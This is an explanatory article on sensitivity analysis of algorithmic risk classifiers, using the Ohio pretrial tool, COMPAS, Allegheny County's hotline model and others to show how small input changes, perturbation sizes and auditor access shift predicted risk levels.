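# Sensitivity analysis of algorithmic risk classifiers: testing how small input changes shift predicted risk levels

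## What a risk classifier is and what a sensitivity test asks

A risk classifier is any rule or model that assigns a person or case to a risk level, such as low, medium or high. Courts use risk classifiers when deciding whom to hold before trial, banks when deciding whom to lend to, and welfare offices when deciding whom to investigate for fraud. They range from rules that fit on a single sheet of paper to machine learning models with hundreds of inputs. A sensitivity analysis tests how strongly a classifier's output depends on small changes in its inputs. An analyst changes one or more facts of a case by a known amount, runs the classifier again and records how much the result changes.

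Most risk classifiers work in two stages. First the classifier turns its inputs into one number, the risk score. The Dutch city of Rotterdam, for instance, ran hundreds of details about each welfare recipient, from address to hobbies, through a model that returned a fraud risk score, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. Then the classifier compares the score with one or more cut-offs, which separate the risk levels. With inputs *x*, a score *s*(*x*) and two cut-offs *a* and *b*, the level is low if *s*(*x*) is below *a*, medium if it is between *a* and *b*, and high if it is above *b*.

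The second stage, which converts scores into levels, discards information. People with quite different scores can share a level, and a tiny difference in score can put two people in different levels. An analyst who looks only at levels will therefore miss some large changes in score and overestimate some tiny ones.

### The Ohio pretrial tool

The Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool (ORAS-PAT) shows both effects with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. It estimates whether a defendant awaiting trial will miss court or face a new arrest. In *The Creation and Validation of the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS)*, Latessa, Lemke and colleagues report gathering over 100 candidate predictors on 452 defendants in seven Ohio counties, collecting follow-up records about a year later, and keeping the seven items associated with failure. They scored the items with a modified Burgess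 method, which gives one point when a risk factor is present and none when it is absent, with a second point available on some items.

The assessor interviews the defendant for 10 to 15 minutes, checks what records there are and adds up the points. The score sheet in the University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pre-Trial Tool (PAT)* (2014) has these items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
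| Age at first arrest | 1 if under 32 |
| Failure-to-appear warrants in the past 24 months | 1 for one warrant, 2 for two or more |
| Three or more prior jail incarcerations | 1 if yes |
| Employment at the time of arrest | 0 if full-time, 1 if part-time, 2 if not employed |
| Residence | 1 if not at the same address for the past six months |
| Illegal drug use in the past six months | 1 if yes |
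| Severe drug use problem | 1 if yes |

The total runs from 0 to 9. A score of 0 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 5 is medium (labeled "moderate" on the sheet) and 6 or more is high.

A defendant with a full-time job and a score of 0 would have scored 2 if she had been out of work. This is the largest change any single item can produce, but her risk level would still have been low.

Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022), in *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, imagine two neighbours, Alex and Barbara, whom the police arrest on the same day for the same nonviolent crime. Both are unemployed, so both start with 2 points. Alex moved into her home seven months ago. Barbara moved in a month later, which makes her a recent mover and gives her a third point, so she is medium risk while Alex is low risk. The example works only if neither woman has a point on any of the other five items and Barbara's move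 falls just inside the six-month window.

How much would hang on that one point? Bambauer and colleagues pair the tool with a California law that would generally have required early release for low-risk defendants and permitted detention for medium-risk ones. A ballot referendum stopped the law before it took effect, so the contrast between a night at home and a night in jail is hypothetical. The one-point step is real. (Whether such a step is unfair is a separate question from whether it exists.)

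The failure rates on the form can make the step from low to medium look bigger than it is. The University of Cincinnati gives a failure rate of 5 percent for the low level and 18 percent for the medium level, counting both missed court dates and new arrests. But these are averages over everyone who scored 0 to 2 and everyone who scored 3 to 5. Neither figure is the rate for people with exactly 2 points or exactly 3, so the two don't prove that a recent move more than triples Barbara's risk.

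Individual items also have thresholds. The scoring guide treats 40 hours of work a week as full-time, 10 to 39 hours as part-time and anything less as unemployment. A defendant could go from 38 hours to 12 without any change in score, while a drop from 40 to 39 adds a point. Small differences in procedure can matter just as much. If a defendant reports being self-employed and the assessor cannot verify it in time, the guide prescribes 2 points, the same as for having no job. The score sheet and the guide, which are part of the same document, also differ on a first arrest at exactly 32, which adds no points under the sheet but one under the guide. A defendant first arrested at that age who has 2 points from other items is therefore low risk under the sheet and medium risk under the guide.

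*National Tools*, an undated count of American pretrial instruments, lists the tool as used in at least five states and 48 counties. The Indiana Courts' *Indiana Pretrial Services Rules* (2026) still provide for assessments with its Indiana successor, the IRAS-PAT.

### The question and its terms

A sensitivity test shows how much a classifier's score would change, and whether the risk level would change, if the facts of a case had been slightly different or a clerk had recorded them slightly wrongly.

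A **baseline case** is the unchanged set of inputs against which the analyst compares every altered version. Alex's inputs, as the assessor recorded them, can serve as one. A **perturbation** is a deliberate change to one or more inputs, such as cutting Alex's time at her address from seven months to five. In a **one-at-a-time test**, the analyst changes a single input and holds all the others at their baseline values. Comparing Alex with her neighbour Barbara is a test of this kind, since their inputs differ in only one value.

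Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, call the baseline a "nominal point" and describe analysis around it as local, because the result holds only near that point. For example, if Alex had been in full-time work, the same change of address would have taken her from 0 points to 1 and left her at low risk. Global methods, including variance-based ones, instead vary the inputs across their whole ranges.

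The **margin** is the distance between a case's score and the nearest cut-off. The Ohio tool counts in whole points, so we can place its cut-offs halfway between scores, at 2.5 and 5.5. Alex's score of 2 has a margin of 0.5, and a score of 0 has a margin of 2.5. A perturbation changes the risk level when it moves the score towards a cut-off by more than the distance to that cut-off. This is why 2 extra points did not change the first defendant's level, while 1 extra point changed Barbara's.

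A margin describes a single case. To describe a set of cases, an analyst needs the **flip rate**, the share of tested cases whose level changes under a given perturbation. The Ohio tool is small enough for an exact count. For a defendant with no point for residence, the other six items allow 108 combinations of points, given that a defendant with no recent drug use cannot get the point for a severe drug problem. A recent move adds one point, so it changes the level only where the other items add up to 2 (13 combinations) or 5 (22 combinations). The flip rate is therefore 35 out of 108, or about 32 percent.

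The same count for the loss of a full-time job, which adds 2 points, gives 47 flips in 72 combinations, or about 65 percent.

Both figures treat every combination as equally common, which is not true of any real court's caseload. A recent move would flip very few defendants if most had 0 or 1 point, but nearly all if almost everyone had 2. The flip rate depends on the people in the sample as well as the formula, so an auditor needs a court's own records to calculate the rate for that court.

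### Two other meanings of "sensitivity"

The word has two further uses in writing about risk classifiers, and they are easy to confuse with this one.

In classification work, sensitivity is often another name for the true positive rate, the share of people who had the outcome whom the classifier had flagged. For a score *s*, a threshold *t* and an outcome *Y* that equals 1 when the event happens, it is the probability P(*s* ≥ *t* | *Y* = 1). AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports a sensitivity of 77 percent for RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. This should mean that 77 percent of the inmates who reoffended had a medium or high rating, but the article reverses it and says that 77 of every 100 inmates with such a rating reoffended. That reading conflicts with an outside researcher's finding, also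 cited in the article, that more than four in five of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong.

The 77 percent comes from comparing ratings with what later happened, without altering any inputs, so it does not measure how stable the ratings are. A classifier that rated every prisoner high risk would have a true positive rate of 100 percent and a flip rate of zero.

The other use comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, where a sensitivity analysis estimates how much something missing from the data could have biased a result. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) applies the idea to risk scores. The paper starts from the fact that a court finds out whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if a judge releases that defendant first. The judge may have acted on something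 that came out at the hearing but wasn't written down. If that unrecorded fact also affects whether the defendant turns up, it is an unmeasured confounder, and released and detained defendants who look identical on paper may carry different risks because of it.

Rambachan and colleagues put bounds on that hidden difference. For people with the same recorded features *X*, they limit how far P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *D* = 0, *X*), the probability for those the judge detained, can be from P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *D* = 1, *X*), the probability for those the judge released. Here *Y*(1) is what would happen if the person were free. They then work out the range of risk predictions consistent with those bounds. When they applied this method to a credit score, different assumptions about the hidden difference changed the predictions substantively. Their analysis varies an assumption about an unrecorded fact, whereas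 Alex's move-in date is on the form and an auditor can change it.

### Where the method came from and who uses it

Sensitivity analysis is older than risk classifiers of this sort and developed around physical and engineering problems. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, suggest 1905 as a starting date, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for variables with a non-linear relation. They trace its later development through Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s and the military planning problems of the Second World War. Razavi and colleagues place the formation of the field in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers became widely available for modelling and analysts could experiment on a model instead of in a field or laboratory. The usual kind of model always returns the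 same answer for the same inputs, as does the Ohio score sheet, so any difference between two runs must come from the change the analyst made.

Chemists were early users of sensitivity analysis, and specialists in nuclear waste wrote some of the first software for it. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) notes that engineers use a version called design sensitivity analysis to improve structures. The uses of sensitivity analysis in environmental modelling include calibrating models and finding out which factors dominate a result, according to *Sensitivity analysis of environmental models* by Pianosi, Beven and colleagues.

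Definitions of sensitivity analysis reflect this ancestry. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* quotes a standard one, which describes the task as learning how uncertainty in the output "can be apportioned to different sources of uncertainty in the model input". This suits a hydrologist who does not know exactly how much water a soil will hold, but it fits a defendant's employment status less well. A classifier's output, unlike a river's flow, is also usually assigned to one of a few levels, so an auditor has to track the level as well as the score.

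Developers can run these tests while they build a model, and so can validators, the bank staff who check models built by colleagues or vendors. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which dates back to 2011, told banks to check the effect of small input changes where appropriate. It warned that unexpectedly large changes in output "can indicate an unstable model". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three federal agencies issued jointly that April, replaced it. The new text does not mention sensitivity analysis by name and leaves the choice of tests to the bank. The British regulator's principles for bank models still include the method, according to *Model risk management*, a summary by the consultancy Forvis Mazars.

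Outside banking, the practice is less consistent. Public auditors can test the classifiers that government agencies use, but an official of Catalonia's justice department confirmed to AlgorithmWatch that RisCanvi had gone eleven years without an external audit. Academics such as Bambauer and colleagues have proposed audits that look specifically for small changes with large effects. Journalists have also done some testing. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports interviewed people who had been investigated for fraud and used their accounts to build typical profiles, including one of a mother struggling financially. The reporters then tested these profiles on the city's model, for which they first had to obtain the code.

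## Getting access to the classifier and choosing baseline cases

An agency's files contain scores only for the original cases, so the auditor has to score the altered versions that a sensitivity test needs. Whether the auditor can do this depends on what the classifier's owner provides.

### Levels of access

| What the auditor has | What it permits |
|---|---|
| The full formula, with coefficients and cut-offs | Exact calculation of the effect of any change on any case |
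| The model file | Unlimited runs on any case, though the reasons for a result may be hard to find |
| The right to submit queries | Runs on chosen cases, up to the number the owner allows |
| Past inputs with their scores | No new runs, only estimates from a substitute model |
| Published totals | Comparisons between groups, but no estimate of sensitivity |

The Ohio score sheet gives an auditor the full formula, as do the published coefficients of a Danish child-protection model. The reporters in Rotterdam had the model file. Querying a model can give equally exact results, but the number of queries may be limited. Testing four changes to each of 20 inputs on 500 cases takes 40,000 queries, plus 500 for the baselines.

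Writers on auditing usually sort access into white-box, grey-box and black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access as having the model's internals and training data, and grey-box access as having the system around the model, such as its logs. Black-box access means having only inputs, outputs and whatever behaviour is visible from outside. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a developer's own staff may have white-box access, while outside researchers often have only black-box access.

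The black-box category is too broad for sensitivity analysis because it includes both auditors who can submit an altered case and auditors who have only a file of old cases. Only the first group can run a test. Without the formula, the model or permission to submit queries, an auditor can only estimate sensitivity from a substitute model. Comparing real people who differ in a single recorded input does not solve this problem, because they may also differ in something the records leave out.

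### Estimating sensitivity from a substitute

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, describe how to build such a substitute. They take past cases with the scores that the black box gave them and train a transparent model, which they call the mimic model, to reproduce those scores. Training minimises the average squared gap between the black box's score *S* and the mimic's score *Ŝ* over *T* cases:

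L = (1/*T*) Σ (*S*(*xₜ*) − *Ŝ*(*xₜ*))²

The mimic is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, with optional terms for pairs of inputs:

*Ŝ*(*x*) = *h*₀ + Σ *hᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *hᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

An auditor can read sensitivities from the mimic's curves. If input *i* appears in no pair term, changing it from *u* to *v* shifts the mimic's score by *hᵢ*(*v*) − *hᵢ*(*u*), regardless of the case's other inputs. If it appears in a pair term, the shift depends on the baseline case. Tan and colleagues rescaled the scores for two of their four classifiers before training the mimics, and an auditor who does this has to convert the results back before comparing them with a cut-off.

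The "compare" half of the method involves training a second model of the same type on people's actual outcomes and looking for inputs that affect the two models' predictions differently. This can show that a classifier gives an input more weight than the outcomes justify. A sensitivity test doesn't need this comparison, except for a check described below.

One way for an auditor to check whether the substitute is any good is to try the method on a classifier whose formula is public. Tan and colleagues used a simple rule for guessing whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. The rule gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 records with it, and the substitute recovered weights of 3, 1 and 1, with 0 for every other input. They also tried the method on the Chicago police's score for involvement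 in a shooting. The substitute gave weight to the eight inputs that the police said they used and none to eight others in the same data.

The other check is how closely the mimic reproduces the classifier's scores. The fit was poor for COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The mimic's typical error (root mean square) was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and more flexible models did no better. Adding data on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

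Tan and colleagues suspected that the records lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses and devised a test for this. If a missing input affects the score and also predicts the outcome, the mimic and the model trained on outcomes should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three classifiers.

A substitute model that fits well can still give the wrong sensitivities. Suppose the true score is 2*a* + 3*b*, the auditor's data include *a* but not *b*, and *b* is on average half a unit higher for each extra unit of *a*. The substitute's weight on *a* will be 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. It may predict real people's scores well, because their *a* and *b* rise together. But a one-at-a-time test changes only *a*, so the true score changes by 2 for each unit of *a*, not 3.5.

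Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that if age correlates with survey answers the auditor lacks, the mimic model in Distill-and-Compare will use age to make up for them and misstate how COMPAS depends on it. After subtracting their estimate of the effect of age from the COMPAS score, they trained two random forests (models that average many decision trees) as their own substitutes, one with race as an input and one without. The errors were 0.524 and 0.533, respectively. The second forest cannot respond to a change of race, yet it fits almost as well as the first, so an auditor can't tell from fit alone whether COMPAS responds to race.

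To isolate the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw scores at each age, assuming that only age contributed to them. They estimated that each year lowers the raw score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. This method avoids the problem of missing survey answers if the assumption is right, but only the company can confirm that.

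The mimic is also less reliable where data are thin. Only 0.5 percent of the people in the COMPAS records were over 70. Because the records cover fewer than 7,000 people, the mimic's curve at those ages depends on about 35 of them at most. The type of mimic matters too, since a straight-line model gives each input a constant effect even if that effect varies in the original classifier.

### How restricted data distort an audit

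Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, measured how much limited data can mislead an auditor. They simulated audits of two models they had trained. One predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using data on 25,835 people. The other predicted whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance, using data on 221,702.

The audits measured group parity, meaning how far predictions or error rates differed between racial groups. Zaccour and colleagues compared three levels of access:

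- **Totals only.** The auditor gets counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights worked from such counts in 2021 when it investigated a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits.
- **Individual records with predictions.** These come with the records or from querying the model. ProPublica, a news organisation, had records of this sort for its 2016 investigation of COMPAS.
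- **Individual records without predictions.** The auditor knows the type of model and its settings, and trains a replica. The French group La Quadrature du Net did something comparable in 2023 with a benefit fraud model, though it had no real records and used invented profiles.

For each setting, the researchers ran the audit on 100 random splits of the data and counted how often the estimate fell inside the 95 percent confidence interval from an audit with complete data.

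Totals remained reliable even with random noise added to protect privacy, unless the noise was heavy or the sample was small. Individual records were less reliable. Cutting the sample by 70 percent reduced the share of estimates inside the interval from 100 to 68 percent. In one case with a true gap of 7 percentage points, more than a tenth of the 1,000-person samples identified the wrong group as disadvantaged.

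Missing data did more harm. The researchers deleted 1 percent of the values of the five most important inputs, for the disadvantaged group only. This left 72 percent of estimates inside the interval when the auditor had predictions, and 25 percent when the auditor had to train a replica. Synthetic records, which software generates to resemble real ones, were close to useless. With three of the generators, at most 8 percent of estimates fell inside the interval.

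The good result for totals does not apply to sensitivity tests, because a table of totals contains no case that an auditor could alter. The percentages do not apply either, because they describe gaps between groups in models with only two possible outputs. Zaccour and colleagues suspect that audits of risk scores would need more detailed data.

An auditor who leaves an input blank where the agency had a value is testing a different baseline. Measuring the sensitivity of a single case takes one record and two runs, but the precision of a flip rate depends on the sample size. For a flip rate *p* in *n* randomly chosen cases, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A flip rate of 32 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 cases and 3 with 1,000.

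Synthetic records are less of a problem when the auditor can query the classifier, because it scores an invented person the same way it scores a real one. But a flip rate (the share of records whose risk level changes) calculated from synthetic records depends on how many of them the generator places near a cut-off, and that proportion may not match the real population.

### Choosing the baseline cases

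Real records are the natural starting point because they contain combinations of facts that actually occur, and a random sample of them lets an auditor estimate the flip rate for that agency's caseload. They also contain mistakes. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) found that pretrial risk datasets, which researchers reuse widely, can have numerous measurement biases and errors. An auditor should therefore compare at least some of the records with the original files.

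A single average case, with every input set to its mean, is a poor baseline because it may describe a person who can't exist. In the COMPAS records, 19 percent of people are women, so the average person would be 0.19 female. An average case can also mislead about whether a small change shifts the risk level. For example, if two Ohio defendants have 1 point and 4 points, one extra point changes neither defendant's level. But their average of 2.5 points is exactly on the line between low and medium, where the slightest change decides the level.

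A baseline with average inputs can also misstate the average effect of a change when the relationship is curved. According to the age estimates of Rudin and colleagues, an extra year lowers the raw score by 0.056 for a 20-year-old and by 0.021 for a 60-year-old, an average of 0.0385. For a 40-year-old, the average age of the two, it lowers the score by 0.032. Using the most common value for each input instead of the mean avoids fractional values, but the combination may still match no real person.

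Constructed profiles, like the struggling mother in Rotterdam, are useful for situations that are rare in the records or of particular public concern. The auditor must make sure that each profile is possible. On the Ohio form, for example, a profile cannot combine a severe drug problem with no recent drug use. Because the auditor chose the profiles, the share of them that flip can't be used to estimate the share that would flip in the caseload.

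Cases near a cut-off deserve extra attention, and to find them the auditor needs the scores, not just the risk levels. These cases will flip to a different level far more often than the caseload as a whole. An auditor who samples them heavily can still estimate the overall flip rate by weighting each group by its share of the caseload. If 10 percent of the caseload is near a cut-off and 60 percent of those cases flip, while 2 percent of the rest do, the overall flip rate is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 7.8 percent.

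A sensible design uses a random sample of real records to estimate the flip rate, which is the share of cases whose predicted risk level changes after a small input change. It adds constructed profiles and extra cases near the cut-offs to look for problems, and it reports the results for each set separately.

### Checks before the first change

The auditor should first run past cases through the classifier to check that it reproduces the recorded scores, even if the formula is published. The practitioner's guide to COMPAS prints an equation that gives age a constant weight, but Rudin and colleagues found that this did not match the scores. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) recounts the company's reply that the guide was an informal description and did not cover transformations of the variables. The company also said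 that the tool counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges.

The same comparison can show that the list of inputs is wrong. The COMPAS questionnaire yields 137 variables, but equivant, which owns the tool, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues put the number used in the violence score at 26 or fewer.

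Next, the auditor should submit the same case twice. The two scores can differ if the classifier has a random component, if the owner updates it between runs, or if it calculates an input such as age from the current date. If the scores differ, the auditor cannot attribute a score change smaller than that difference to a perturbation.

The test should also cover everything that happens to the data before it reaches the formula. QRISK2 is a calculator that British doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. In 2016 the supplier of one records system found that its built-in version of QRISK2 had been translating medical codes wrongly. Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to doctors' practices, that scores could be wrong when the software filled in the patient's details from the record, but not when a doctor typed them in. An auditor who typed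 in test cases would therefore have missed the error.

The regulator, the MHRA (2016), confirmed that QRisk2 scores may have been too high or too low. Up to 270,000 patients were affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). Geddes noted that the average error seemed relatively small and that the main danger was to patients whose score had crossed the treatment threshold.

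Missing values need the same care. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores calls to a child-abuse hotline to help staff decide which to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault that made some database lookups return 0 when the true value was something else. A failed lookup therefore gave the formula the same input as a family with no history. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were not. A further 7.5 percent of calls got no score, so an auditor who blanks out an input may get no result instead of a different one.

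Rules applied to the formula's output can hide a change or create one. The Allegheny tool runs two models on every child in a call, which estimate the chance of removal from home and the chance of another call. It converts each probability to a whole number from 1 to 20 and shows staff only the highest. If two siblings' highest scores are 12 and 17, a perturbation that raises the first to 16 leaves the displayed score at 17. Rounding to whole numbers also hides small changes. The cut-off for a "mandatory" investigation is 18, but it applies only to the removal score, so a call can show 19 without getting the label.

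Even when a case is labelled mandatory for investigation, staff can decline to investigate the family if a supervisor agrees. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff sent 66 percent of cases with this label for investigation, and 57 percent of those labelled by mistake. An auditor should therefore record the score, the level and the final decision separately, and should not count a changed level as a changed decision.

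## Choosing how much to change each input

Once an auditor can run the classifier and has a set of baseline cases, they decide how much to change each input. The simplest rule is to change every input by the same percentages. For example, raising and lowering each input by 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent gives eight altered versions of every case for each input.

### Fixed percentages

If the baseline value is *x* and the percentage change is *p*, the tested value is *x*′ = *x*(1 + *p*/100). A monthly income of €2,000 becomes €2,200 when *p* = 10 and €1,800 when *p* = −10.

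This rule fits in one sentence, so another auditor can easily repeat the test. It needs no data on the wider caseload, which helps an auditor who has only the formula. It also gives the same result whether the file records income in euros or in thousands of euros. *Sensitivity analysis of a branching process evolving on a network* (2015), a paper with applications to epidemics, favours proportional changes for this reason, since inputs and outputs may be on different scales. A test of this kind yields an **elasticity**, the percentage change in the score divided by the percentage change in the input:

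*E* = (Δ*s*/*s*) / (Δ*x*/*x*)

If a 10 percent rise in income lowers a score from 0.50 to 0.48, the score has fallen by 4 percent and the elasticity is −0.4.

Health economists often use fixed percentages when they test estimates of what a treatment costs, but there is no agreed figure. *Step-by-step guideline for disease-specific costing studies in low- and middle-income countries* uses 20 percent in its worked example and notes that the choice is often arbitrary when good information is lacking. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of adebrelimab in combination with chemotherapy for first-line treatment* uses 25 percent because 10 percent might understate the uncertainty and 50 percent might overstate it. *Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Ritlecitinib Compared With No Treatment*, a study of a drug for hair loss, instead takes its ranges from published 95 percent confidence intervals and uses 20 percent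 only where there are none. Australia's official guidance on drug subsidies, PBAC's *Uncertainty analysis*, also calls for ranges based on interval estimates, and for a broad range where little is known.

Costs are positive and usually well above zero, so changing one by a percentage at least produces a possible value, but this may not be true of many facts in a case file.

### Where percentages break down

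Changing an input by a percentage does nothing when its value is zero. Decision Support, the Danish child-protection model, scores notifications, which are reports of concern about a child. *Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) gives an average of 0.0306 for one of the model's inputs, the number of interventions in the past 180 days. Any nonzero count is at least 1, so at most 3.06 percent of the records can have a value above zero. A percentage change would leave the rest unchanged, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that interventions have no effect on the score.

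Percentage changes also cause problems for counts above zero. Adding 10 percent to one arrest gives 1.1 arrests, which is impossible. A linear formula still returns a score for it, while a decision tree treats 1.1 as either 1 or 2, depending on where its split falls. Rounding to whole numbers avoids impossible values, but then the test reaches only people with long records. A 1 percent change has no effect on counts below 50, a 10 percent change has none on counts below 5, and a 20 percent change has none on counts below 3.

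Percentage changes are meaningless for yes/no items. If the file uses 1 for yes and 0 for no, a 10 percent increase turns a yes into 1.1 and leaves a no at 0. The same increase can push other inputs past their upper limit. For example, someone who worked 11 of the past 12 months would have worked 12.1.

The effect of a percentage change also depends on where the scale's zero is. A 10 percent increase turns 10 °C into 11 °C. The same temperature in Fahrenheit is 50 °F, and a 10 percent increase turns it into 55 °F, or 12.8 °C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, a 10 percent increase gives the equivalent of 38.3 °C.

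Multiplying an input by 1.1 doesn't raise the real value by 10% if developers have standardised the input, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around the average). Zero then stands for the average case, so the multiplication moves each value 10% further from the average. In the Danish data, the average age is 9.6308 years and the standard deviation is 4.8251, so a nine-year-old has a standardised age of −0.131. Multiplying standardised age by 1.1 makes the nine-year-old 23 days younger and a 17-year-old about nine months older, whereas raising their real ages by 10% would add 0.9 and 1.7 years respectively.

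The same percentage change can be plausible for one input and implausible for another. Ten percent is a large change in an adult's height but a trivial one in a bank balance. The STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes* notes that local tests vary every value in the same way "rather than in relation to observed variability or uncertainty".

### Other ways to set the size

A **one-unit change** sets *x*′ = *x* ± 1, so one prior arrest becomes two or none. This is the natural choice for counts because it is the smallest possible change. It works less well for measured quantities, whose units are set by convention. An extra year of age and an extra euro of income are both one unit, so comparing their effects is a poor guide to which input matters more.

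Each input can be changed by **a fraction of its standard deviation**, so that *x*′ = *x* ± *kσ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation and *k* is a fraction such as 0.1. With *k* = 0.1, a child's age in the Danish model changes by 0.48 years. The result doesn't depend on the input's unit or on where its scale places zero. The method fails for rare events. The number of times a child was placed outside the home in the past year has a standard deviation of 0.1777, so the smallest possible change, one placement, is 5.6 standard deviations.

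**A step in percentile rank.** The auditor finds the share of cases at or below the baseline value, *F*(*x*), adds or subtracts a step *δ*, and converts the new rank back into a value: *x*′ = *Q*(*F*(*x*) ± *δ*). *Robustness*, in the documentation of PiML, a Python toolbox for testing models, gives an example with the ten values 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. A 3 has a rank of 0.7, and adding a step of 0.12 gives 0.82. The nearest available rank is 0.8, so the 3 becomes 40.

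The method produces only values that occur in the data, but going from 3 to 40 is a large change. The same step would not change the other two 3s, which are at ranks 0.5 and 0.6. An auditor who uses ranks should therefore also report the changes in the original units.

To change a categorical input, the auditor replaces category *c* with another category *c*′. On the Ohio form, for example, the auditor can change a defendant's employment from full-time to part-time or to none. An input with *m* categories allows *m* − 1 switches from any baseline, and an auditor who runs them all does not have to choose among them.

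An auditor can change each input by **the size of the known recording error**, using *x*′ = *x* ± *e*, where *e* comes from checking a sample of records against the original files. If the check found move-in dates that were wrong by up to two months, the auditor would test Alex's seven months at her address as five and as nine, and five would make her medium risk. This is the best design for finding out whether ordinary clerical mistakes change risk levels, but it requires checking the records first.

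Some limits apply to any design. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) advises making changes that are physically possible, within the input's range and large enough that the computer's rounding errors don't distort the result.

### Adding random noise

Instead of moving an input by a set amount, an auditor can add random noise to it many times and measure how much the output varies. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, developed a version of this at the bank Wells Fargo. For numerical input *j*, the change is

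Δ*xⱼ* = *εⱼ* × *b* × *σⱼ*

where *εⱼ* is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *b* is the "budget", a percentage that sets the size of the noise. With a budget of 2 percent, 99.7 percent of changes are smaller than 6 percent of a standard deviation. If a change takes a value outside the range in the data, the method moves it back to the minimum or maximum.

In this basic version, which the paper calls "raw", the noise has the same typical size for everyone. An adaptive version divides each input's values into bands and adds less noise where values are close together. For example, a €1,000 change matters more among people with small debts than among the few with very large ones.

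The method rounds whole-number inputs after adding noise, so noise of less than 0.5 has no effect. With a 5 percent budget, the noise added to a Danish child's age would have a standard deviation of 0.24 years, and only about 4 percent of draws would change the age. The number of notifications in the past 90 days would almost never change. Prakash and colleagues had the same problem with their data and increased the noise for whole-number inputs.

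Categories have no natural distance between them, so Prakash and colleagues derived one from outcomes. In their data on credit card customers in Taiwan, the default rate was 23.5 percent for people with a university education, 25.6 percent for those who finished at high school and 7.7 percent for the "others" group. University therefore counts as close to high school and far from "others", and a small budget for changes allows a switch from university to high school but not to "others". The method also allows only combinations of categories that occur in the training data. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their distance may not reflect real similarity. The distance also favours a stable result, because a model that has learned the default rates will react least to a switch between groups with similar rates.

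PiML handles categories more simply. It selects a share of cases at random and redraws each one's category according to how common the categories are. The draw can return the original category, so if three categories make up 30, 30 and 40 percent of the data, selecting 30 percent of cases changes only about 20 percent of all cases.

To measure stability, Prakash and colleagues perturb each case *K* times and take the root mean square of the changes in its prediction:

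*V* = √( (1/*K*) Σ (*ŷₖ* − *ŷ*)² )

Here *ŷ* is the baseline prediction and *ŷₖ* is the prediction after perturbation *k*. Averaging *V* over all cases gives one number per model. PiML instead measures how much accuracy declines, assuming that the true outcome stays the same. Accuracy can hide instability because it stays the same if as many predictions flip from wrong to right as from right to wrong. An auditor interested in flips therefore has to count them directly.

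Prakash and colleagues compared three models that predict default from the Taiwanese data: a generalised linear model, boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and a neural network. They perturbed each test case 100 times, with a limit of 5 percent for numerical inputs and 20 percent for categorical ones. Under raw noise, the linear model was the most stable by most measures, followed by the trees and then the network.

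Which model was most stable depended on which inputs were changed. Under small changes to the numerical inputs alone, the trees were the least stable. When only the categories were changed, the trees were the most stable and the network the least, because the network gave categories more weight. The trees were ultimately preferred, as they predicted best on new data and were not much more volatile than the linear model.

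The type of noise mattered even more. At a 5 percent budget on the numerical inputs, the same network's average shift was 0.499 with raw noise and 0.149 with adaptive noise, and the other two models' shifts also fell by about 70 percent. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test design, and Prakash and colleagues recommend theirs mainly for comparing models.

The main experiment may never have changed anyone's sex. The three categorical inputs were sex, education and marital status, and each can contribute a distance of up to 1. If the inputs had equal weight, a budget of 20 percent allowed a total distance of 0.6, which is less than the 1 needed to switch someone's sex.

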